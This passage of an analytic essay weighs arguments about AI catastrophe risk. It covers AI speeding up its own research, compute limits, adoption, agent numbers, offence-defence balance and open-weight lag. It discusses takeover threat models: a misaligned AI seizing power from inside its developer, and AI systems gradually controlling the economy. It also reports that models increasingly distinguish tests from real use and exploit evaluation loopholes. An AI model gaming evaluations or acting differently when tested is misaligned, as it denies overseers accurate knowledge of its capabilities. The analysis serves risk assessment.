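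Davidson expects the correction to be small. Suppose a company trains this year's model with 3 × 10^25 calculations and finds that last year's methods would have needed 10^26 to match it. The new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tests them at last year's smaller scale instead, the gain might be 2.5 times. That would lower the measured growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter, so an estimate of 1.2 would become 0.9. These figures are again invented and can't show whether the real r is above or below 1, but if it is close to 1, even a small correction could move the estimate from one side of 1 to the other. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed for a proper estimate.

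### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

In the model, twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. In reality they might not, because they test most of their ideas by training AI models, which takes chips. If the supply of chips stayed fixed, more AI researchers would be waiting for the same chips.

If experiments take up a tenth of the time in a research project and nobody can shorten them, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times as fast. If they take up half the time, it would be only twice as fast. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year. A bottleneck in computing power for experiments is therefore more likely to prevent the most extreme scenarios than to prevent dangerous ones.

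People who doubt the bottleneck can answer that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers might also choose their experiments better, or learn more from small ones. Davidson's example suggests a limit to how much small experiments can teach. A researcher who tried the new design only in a small run would see a gain of 10% and might drop it, without learning that the gain would be four times as large in a large run.

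In practice, the supply of chips is still growing, but more slowly than it did. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. But growth in computing power understates growth in what the chips can do. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which computing power grew 2.6-fold.

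Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output appears to be far outpacing supply. A company that assigns more chips to AI researchers therefore has fewer for paying customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year. No company's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for long, so progress from adding computing power will probably slow unless chip production speeds up, though software could keep improving quickly.

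### What AI contributes to AI research

AI already does much of the programming. *Notes*, a series of informal updates from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, discusses Anthropic's report that its staff add eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. But more code doesn't always mean more progress. In March 2026 METR looked at AI-written software changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests, and found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half.

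A similar gap appears in research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and its performance on open-ended ones. They note that most tests of whether AI could take over AI research use checkable tasks, on which AI has improved rapidly. When they asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

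This is a real obstacle to an intelligence explosion, because the model above assumes that AI does all the research, including choosing what to work on. If people still have to choose, they will limit how fast research can go. But some of the most valuable work in AI has a very clear measure of success. Developers can score a new training method by how well the resulting model predicts text, and can let AI agents try thousands of variations. OpenAI said in November that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in this part of training as soon as 2027. Making those advances would take far less judgement than running a whole research programme.

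### The trend in 2026

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that this measure is key to understanding progress in AI, and he published OpenAI's record of it.

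In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) compared the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means that the probability a model typically gives to the correct next piece of text is now rising by about 17% a year, up from 2%. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power used in training, would have predicted a slowdown.

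If AI had begun to speed up AI research, one would expect a sharp break, but other causes could produce one too. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model completed around March 2026 then combined two years of ordinary human research, and OpenAI had unused computing power to apply to its successors. This explanation fits the timing well, and gw thinks others should have to disprove it before they accept a more exciting one. If it is right, the loss should go back to falling slowly once OpenAI has worked through the backlog, whereas a feedback loop would keep it falling fast or make it fall faster.

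Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in reply and noted that they don't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. So AI might keep improving even if pretraining stalled. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think later training alone could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

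Broader measures of capability show a less dramatic change than the loss does. Two such indexes show no break in 2026, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). As a possible explanation for the difference, METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

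But these measures had already sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures accelerated around when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, rose in a straight line. Progress has kept up since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's capability index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

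Sceptics have read the data differently. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (February 2026) fitted an S-curve, which rises ever faster and then levels off, to METR's measurements of AI capability and concluded that it had already passed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow. They report that METR's own S-curves put that point far in the future. An S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth until it begins to bend, so small differences in method can move the estimated inflection point by years. This makes such fits a poor guide to when progress will slow, whichever side uses them.

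El Louadi's evidence for a slowdown has more specific problems. He reports that annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, shrank from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. He also presents a smooth curve of falling loss as evidence that no acceleration had begun, but he calculated the curve from a scaling law and the growth in computing power, so it would have been smooth regardless of how the models actually performed. His observation that people had designed every major advance up to 2025 is better evidence that the feedback loop had not yet begun.

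The data up to December 2026 provide no evidence that progress is already slowing, but they also don't establish that AI is driving its own improvement. The evidence for the break that METR analysed comes only from OpenAI's figures, and the faster trend covers less than a year.

### Limits on adoption

Even if AI improves quickly in the laboratory, its effects on the world might arrive slowly. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or insurance risk. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They think safety is a major reason. One tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, and experiences like that make institutions careful. Developers also have to learn from real-world use, which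 can be slow. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because nobody could safely put thousands of bad ones on the road to gather data.

The AI Futures Project replies that this argument looks only at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably answer that wide use can still be shallow. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

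The group's better point is that the danger depends on adoption by particular users, which in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's approval to use its own model for research, and its staff are better at using AI than anyone. Slow adoption by hospitals and insurers would not help prevent an intelligence explosion inside such a company.

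The group is less convincing when it says that better learning could remove the delays. It argues that self-driving cars have taken a long time to develop because current methods need so much data, whereas teenagers learn to drive in a few months. That may be right about driving, but a drug trial takes years partly because doctors have to wait to see what happens to the patients, and better learning would not remove that wait.

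In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects, and that AI's role in AI research would probably grow gradually. Kapoor and colleagues now call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan regular tests for early signs of self-improvement. They still expect human and organisational change to determine how fast AI transforms society.

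However, they don't want all of these delays to last. They accept that clinical trials would hold back new medicines even if AI discovered drugs much faster, and they want to know how to speed up the testing. This is sensible policy, but it means that slow adoption isn't a fixed barrier. People will work to remove it wherever it harms their interests, and competition will make them do so sooner.

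Slow adoption also protects people more from some kinds of catastrophe than from others. It directly delays a gradual loss of human influence, since that happens only as people hand over their work and decisions to AI. It does less to stop a misaligned AI from seizing power, because such an AI might begin its attempt inside the company that built it.

Slow adoption hardly helps against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in another Knight First Amendment Institute essay that attackers don't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. They say their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI and on how well society can withstand attacks. Slow adoption may even favour attackers, because a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while the hospital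 he is attacking may spend a year deciding whether to buy the software that would stop him.

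## How capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe

Slow progress and slow adoption give people time, but how much depends on how far AI has to improve before it becomes dangerous. The catastrophe threshold is the lowest capability that would allow a catastrophe. It differs between routes to catastrophe, so a limit on AI capability rules out catastrophe only if it is below the lowest threshold.

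No single scale ranks intelligence, so "below" here refers to specific abilities. A route to catastrophe usually takes several abilities, and a ceiling blocks the route if it puts at least one of them out of reach for both AI systems and the people working with them. The ceiling doesn't help if the attackers can supply the missing ability themselves, as when an AI can't handle a test tube but the terrorist using it can.

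The table shows what a ceiling at the level of the best humans would do.

| Route | What AI has to supply | What else the route needs | Effect of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to a malicious group | Expert knowledge the group lacks | People, materials and a place to work | Leaves it open, because human experts already have the knowledge |
| Many human-level systems acting together | Skilled work in very large amounts | A shared aim, and access to money, machines or institutions | Leaves it open, because the strength comes from numbers |
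| One system far above humans | Plans or inventions beyond any human team | Some means of acting on the world | Blocks it |

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system's effective power depends on its autonomy, resources, the authority people give it and its coordination with other systems, as well as its cognitive abilities. Superhuman test scores therefore don't establish that a model is dangerous, and a specialised model with modest scores can be dangerous if enough important decisions depend on it.

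How capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe also depends on society's defences. A few hundred soldiers with modern weapons could probably have defeated the Inca Empire, but they would lose to a modern state. Similarly, an AI that could have seized power in 2022 might fail once people have had years of practice at monitoring such systems. The capability needed can also fall as people connect AI to more of the machinery they rely on.

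### Why one clever system may not be enough

People often argue that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would dominate humans. Grace, like Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks human power comes mainly from accumulated knowledge, but she also credits coordination between huge numbers of people. For example, a genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans.

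An AI can read much of what people have written, so it wouldn't start where Alice did. But by the same argument, one slightly superhuman system would still be limited in what it could do. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and Grace notes that adding the mathematician John von Neumann did not drastically shorten it. She thinks anyone who expects a system somewhat smarter than a person to make better weapons than such a project is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

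Grace also doubts that intelligence usually wins out over other advantages. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, a benefit far too small to let them dominate others. She argues that humans differ enough for such comparisons to be informative. In chess, for example, the gap between the best and worst human players is large, even compared with the gap between an amateur and a program that moves at random.

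This is good evidence that being clever doesn't make an individual powerful. But an AI company can make a million copies of a model, which no one can do with a clever person.

### The argument from numbers

If power comes from societies, a society of AI systems might have a lot of it. Grace accepts that a set of AI systems could together be more capable than a large number of people, and she guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. Her best objection to fears of a lone superhuman system is therefore also a reason to worry about large numbers of human-level systems.

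The argument from numbers goes like this:

1. Organisations of ordinary people can cause catastrophes.
2. Human-level AI systems could do the work that such organisations need.
3. Developers can run very many copies of such a system.
4. So human-level AI systems, in large enough numbers, could cause a catastrophe.

History supports the first premise, since the armies and governments that killed millions of people in the twentieth century had no superhuman members. The second is more doubtful, because some of the work is physical and some takes more skill than AI has yet shown. The conclusion also assumes that the copies would work towards the same end, which is a separate dispute.

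The third premise depends partly on the total amount of AI labour, an empirical question that Grace notes the usual argument for catastrophe skips. She says AI systems could probably take over the world if together they were as capable as a million human civilisations, but probably not if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann.

### How many copies could run at once

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many AI agents the world's chips could run, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. The supply of a special kind of memory limits the production of AI chips, so they projected shipments of that memory from 2025 through 2027. They converted the shipments into an equivalent number of NVIDIA GB300 chips, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run.

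They found that agents using the most capable models could work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week and an employee works about 40, so each agent counts as 4.2 employees. That is equivalent to 33 million to 167 million agents running at once. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the figure is about 1.9 billion.

*NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports a benchmark in which each GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents at once, compared with 1.4 on the older H200. According to NVIDIA, the benchmark uses DeepSeek V4 Pro and requires a speed of 20 or 60 tokens (pieces of words) per second for each agent. At that rate, running 1.9 billion agents on the cheaper model would take roughly 33 million GB300s. With a top model, each of those chips would run about one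 to five agents.

Two further assumptions give figures for the present. The first is that capacity will grow 4.6-fold in 2027, as Li found it did over a recent year. Dividing the 2027 figures by 4.6 then gives an estimate for the end of 2026. The second is that one GB300 is equivalent to 2.5 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips. Epoch AI (2026) puts the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 600,000 GB300-equivalents under this assumption.

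| Chips | Agents using a top model | Agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 alone | 0.6 to 3 million | 35 million |
| World, end of 2026 | 7 to 36 million | 410 million |
| World, end of 2027 | 33 to 167 million | 1.9 billion |

These figures are upper limits because they assume that every chip runs agents day and night, with none training new models or waiting in a warehouse for a data centre. They also assume that the benchmark's results hold for real work and for every chip. If only a fifth of the chips ran agents, about 1.4 to 7 million agents using a top model could run at the end of 2026. Slower growth in 2027 would raise the 2026 figures, because the estimate works backwards from the end of 2027. With 2.6-fold growth in 2027, the world's chips could run 13 to 64 million agents at the end of 2026.

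Even the low figures are large. In hours alone, 24,000 agents could match the Manhattan Project's hundred thousand workers, and that is at most 4% of the agents Colossus 2 could run. Grace imagined that AI might start as a tiny fraction of the world's cognitive labour and take several decades to become most of it. But by the end of 2027, the top models could supply more hours than the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

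But hours worked don't measure how much useful work gets done. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI tested six leading models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Copies of one model also tend to share its weaknesses. If one copy misunderstands a problem, a million others may misunderstand it in the same way, whereas a million people would bring different knowledge and catch some of each other's mistakes. So the third premise looks sound, and a sceptic should question the second.

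### What AI systems lack besides intelligence

Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and operated factories, which no number of chatbots could have done. Waiting for materials, running machines and doing experiments also take time. Grace suggests that AI might make science extremely fast only where thinking was the main bottleneck. The need for physical work raises the level of capability an AI would need to seize power by itself. It raises that level much less for an AI helping a malicious group, since the group can do the physical work, and hardly at all for an attack that happens entirely on computers.

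Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Grace compares AI with people who have AI tools. An AI agent making art in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a 2022 artist using the latest image generators. An agent does have the advantages that it can take the final goal into account at every step and doesn't lose time passing work back and forth. Grace thinks these advantages matter most in brief, fast tasks, and that the gap could be small in large, important ones.

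That depends on how much AI labour each person has to direct. If American knowledge workers divided all the work that the top models could do at the end of 2027, each would have the equivalent of one to seven full-time assistants. A person can plausibly manage seven. With the cheaper model, each would have 80, and most people would have to accept the work without checking it.

Society may also limit an AI's power. A person's power depends on whether she has a job, property, a vote and people who listen to her. An AI may have none of these, and its owners keep whatever it earns. People may also avoid relying on systems whose values they can't verify, even when those systems perform as well as a human. Grace concludes that systems of around human ability are unlikely to destroy the world immediately, and that amassing power will be harder for them than many people imagine.

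She also compares AI to corporations, which pursue goals that often conflict with the public's and can do far more than any individual. The standard argument for catastrophe seems to imply that corporations should have destroyed us, yet people mostly keep them under control. The obvious reply is that a corporation needs human employees, who can refuse, resign or call the police. A corporation staffed by AI would lack that restraint, so the comparison becomes less reassuring as AI does more of the work.

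### Collective control of the economy

Most of these objections concern an AI that tries to gain power from outside, starting with very little. Critics of Grace's argument reply that AI systems could together gain control of the economy, even if none could break out alone.

On this account, companies hand over purchasing, hiring and investment because AI does them better or more cheaply. The systems don't visibly break the law, and people still legally own everything. But the owners increasingly depend on decisions they can't understand, and find it harder to get what they want. The AI already decides how its owner's money is spent and runs the existing factories, so it doesn't need wages or property of its own, or to build new factories.

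This route requires AI that is good and cheap enough for organisations to prefer it to people in most of the important jobs. Epoch AI's test suggests that models have not generally reached that level. But competition will keep pushing them towards it. For example, if one political party uses AI to place its advertisements, the other needs a better AI to win, and each improvement makes the next one more valuable.

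Grace's defenders can answer that people already live among corporations and governments that outmanoeuvre them, and are still much better off than in the Stone Age. Owners who notice bad results can also replace a system, or use other AI systems to check it. These are reasons to think that handing over work need not end badly. But anyone who gives them accepts the point about capability, because the reasons depend on people being able to take the work back, not on the AI being weak.

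### The thresholds that developers set

AI companies have tried to make the idea of a threshold testable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Typically, the company commits to adding certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability.

OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI wants to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. That is well short of millions of deaths, so a model can cross a company's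 threshold without being able to cause a catastrophe.

Several models released in 2025 came close enough to such thresholds to worry their developers. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies added safeguards after tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic added them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added them to ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company said it had definitive evidence that its model had reached the threshold.

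"Could not rule out" is a weaker judgement than "reached". Suppose a model answers every written question about a dangerous virus correctly. The developer can no longer argue that the model knows too little to help, but still doesn't know whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory, which only trials with people can measure. The developer adds safeguards anyway because a missing safeguard could do far more harm than an unnecessary one. These judgements therefore count against the claim that AI is obviously too weak to help, but they don't show that it can already cause a catastrophe.

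Reassuring test results have also become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that the world's risk management frameworks are "still immature" and have few quantitative benchmarks.

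### Why extinction takes more

An AI might be able to cause a catastrophe but still be far from able to cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and very different circumstances, and that some could adapt even after a global disaster. A pathogen that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive, roughly the population of Germany. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why every attempt to stop the disaster, survive it or recover from it would fail.

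They express the relation with a formula:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here C is an acute catastrophe, E is an existential outcome, and Q is the chance that humanity avoids an existential outcome if the catastrophe happens. The last term covers existential outcomes that involve no acute disaster, such as a gradual and permanent loss of control. As a made-up example, if the chance of an acute catastrophe is 10%, Q is 95% and the last term is 1%, the total is 1.5%, and two thirds of that comes from outcomes with no acute disaster.

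Q also depends on the cause of the catastrophe. Survivors of a terrorist attack can start to rebuild, but a misaligned AI that has taken over might stop survivors from doing so. The gap between the thresholds for catastrophe and extinction is therefore probably widest for misuse.

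## When defenders can outpace attackers

If AI becomes capable enough to help people cause a catastrophe, safety from misuse depends on whether everyone else can stop them. According to the competitive balance response, everyone else can, because most people mean well. Applied to misuse, this argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Well-meaning people have AI at least as good as the attackers' AI.
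2. They use it for defence.
3. The defence is in place before the attack.
4. Society can survive whatever gets through.
5. So attackers with AI will not cause a catastrophe.

The companies that build the most capable models sell them mainly to law-abiding customers and block some dangerous requests, which supports the first premise. Attackers can turn to open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone run them and remove their safeguards, and this is the usual objection to the premise. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws, though it trailed both at turning flaws into attacks. But defenders can download the same models, so open weights don't put them behind attackers, which is enough for the first premise.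 Whether having equally capable models is enough to protect people depends on how hard defence is compared with attack.

The second premise can fail because many organisations can't afford defence. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended. They are optimistic because of the history of automatic tools for finding software flaws. For years these tools have worked on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders paid for most of the development and often got more out of the tools, because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. This history is good evidence about companies that write widely used software, but weaker evidence about a hospital that only runs the software and has nobody to test it.

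### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing it. It determines how large a majority the defenders need. Suppose defenders control 99% of the world's AI and attackers control 1%. The defenders have enough if it takes $50 of defence to stop each dollar of attack, but not if it takes $200.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that many definitions treat the balance as a fixed ratio, when it can change as both sides invest more. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can go around it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border far more than doubles its value. In the Second World War, Germany went around the end of France's Maginot Line, and cost seems to have been a significant reason France hadn't extended it. If both countries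 had spent twice as much, France might have gained more than Germany.

They expect the same pattern in several kinds of conflict. When both sides invest little, extra investment helps the attacker, who can concentrate on gaps in the defense, but when both already invest a lot, it helps the defender, who starts to run out of gaps to close. AI makes some work, such as searching for software flaws, much cheaper for everyone, which has the same effect as a large increase in both sides' budgets.

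### A hundred software flaws

Their software model is simple enough to work through. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. Defenders fix whatever they find, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders have missed. On average there are

100 · p · (1 − p)

of these. At p = 0.1 the attacker finds ten flaws and the defenders have missed nine of them. At 0.5 the attacker has 25 usable flaws. At 0.9 the number is back down to nine, and at 0.99 it is about one. Better tools for both sides therefore make the system less safe until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that.

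The attacker and defender may not be equally strong. If a weak defender finds half of 100 flaws and a strong attacker finds 90%, the attacker can use 100 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 flaws, more than in any of the equal cases. If the strengths are reversed, the attacker can use only five. A hospital with last year's tools could easily be the weak defender, even if well-meaning people have the best AI.

An average of one usable flaw still leaves a substantial risk, because the attacker may need only one. At p = 0.99, the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is about 63%. To bring that chance below 1%, both sides would have to find about 99.99% of the flaws. Real defenders also have other protections, such as backups and separate networks, so one flaw rarely leads to disaster.

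The model may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that overlap helps the defender. If two sides with identical tools each find the same 50 flaws, the attacker has none that the defender missed. Attackers and defenders who run the same AI models might overlap more than human experts do. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, but think automation would favour defence in the long run if defenders could find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

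Some conflicts never reach the stage where more investment helps the defender. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, two missiles get through if ten come, and twenty get through if a hundred come. When both sides spend more, more missiles get through, because the ship can't fire enough interceptors to make up for the larger attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for future work, so we can't assume that biology follows the same pattern as software.

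### Fixes that arrive late or never

The formula assumes that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it. In practice somebody has to write the fix, and then every user has to install it. If a share u of the flaws that defenders know about is still open when the attack comes, the attacker can use

100 · p · (1 − p · (1 − u))

flaws instead.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix everything at once | If a fifth of known flaws are still open | If half are still open |
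|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 21 | 50 |

If half or more of the known flaws stay unfixed, improving both sides' tools keeps helping the attacker and never starts to favour defence. So defenders may gain more from installing fixes faster than from finding more flaws. A fix can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

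Some flaws can't be patched. A factory may depend on a machine whose maker no longer exists, and there is no quick way to make people immune to a new virus. For flaws like these, u is 1 and the formula becomes 100 · p, so every improvement in finding them helps only the attacker. Defenders have to replace the machine, isolate it or find another kind of protection, all of which take longer than a software update.

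### Lead time

Defenders don't have to outpace attackers permanently if they get each new capability first. Lead time is the period between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. Suppose a leading model gains a new hacking skill on 1 January, its developer gives defenders access that day, and an open-weight model catches up on 1 June. A browser company that ships fixes within weeks is ready in time, but a hospital that takes a year to replace its software is exposed for seven months.

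The lag of open-weight models behind the frontier is the best available measure of defenders' lead time, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats it as time to prepare. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag on hacking tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, gave a similar figure.

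Sudden advances by the leading developers haven't given defenders much more time either. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In July, a joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was significantly less capable than the newest closed models. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available as an open-weight model in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new Kimi model matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

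Estimates for general ability vary more. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the leading public model, and the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI had put the average lag since January at four months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI (2026) later judged GLM-5.2, from June, to be similar to a closed model from the previous December.

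Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones, probably because developers of open models train on the public questions or very similar tasks. If so, the shorter estimates are too low, and the lag on real work may be longer still. However, some private tests ran the open models through outside companies whose faulty set-ups may have lowered the scores.

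So defenders probably have a lead time of three to ten months. These figures describe gaps that have already closed, and the next one could be longer or shorter. They also leave out unreleased models. A company may reach a capability months before the public sees it, but this gives defenders more time only if the company lets them use the model or tells them what it found. Z.ai deliberately created some lead time when it gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first.

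Attackers may also benefit from falling prices. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later. By the time a capability spreads, an attacker may be able to afford more than forty attempts for what one originally cost.

### When one failure is too many

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom describes a world in which the fourth premise is false. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

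Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom thinks this was luck, since nobody knew how hard bombs would be to make when the research began. If they had been easy to make, leaks would have undermined a ban on physics research, or the ban would have failed in other countries, and no government could have collected all the glass and metal.

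Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

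In such a world, a majority of good people is no protection. Suppose one person in ten million would destroy a city if it were easy. If all eight billion people had the means, there would be 800 attackers. Defenders who stopped 99% of them would still lose eight cities, which would be horrific, but most of the world would survive. But if each attack could kill billions, the defenders would have to stop all 800. To keep the chance of even one success below 1%, they would have to hold each attacker's chance of success to about 1 in 80,000.

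How effective defences must be depends on how much harm one successful attack does. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. He thinks most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a single bulky nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably fall within a few years if it were a pathogen that could kill billions after one release.

In another of his examples, no one has to be malicious. If the country that struck first could destroy its rival's weapons and escape retaliation, two governments that both wanted peace might each attack for fear that the other would. The second premise would then fail, because well-meaning governments would have a strong reason to use their best technology for attack.

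Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and thinks only that nobody should be confident it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is sceptical that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend. He also warns against making policy from extreme cases. It is fair to ask for data from anyone who says the danger has been growing steadily. But the hypothesis is about a technology that nobody has found yet, and a single discovery of that kind could come without an earlier trend.

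Tabarrok (2023) argues from history in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that the balance between attack and defence seldom shifts much. Debate about his essay centred on a long record of death rates in conflict, which shows no clear trend despite enormous changes in weapons. Cullen O'Keefe replies in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. For example, no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, partly because governments fear retaliation. Retaliation is a much weaker deterrent against a terrorist who expects to die.

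### Restricting dangerous models or building resilience

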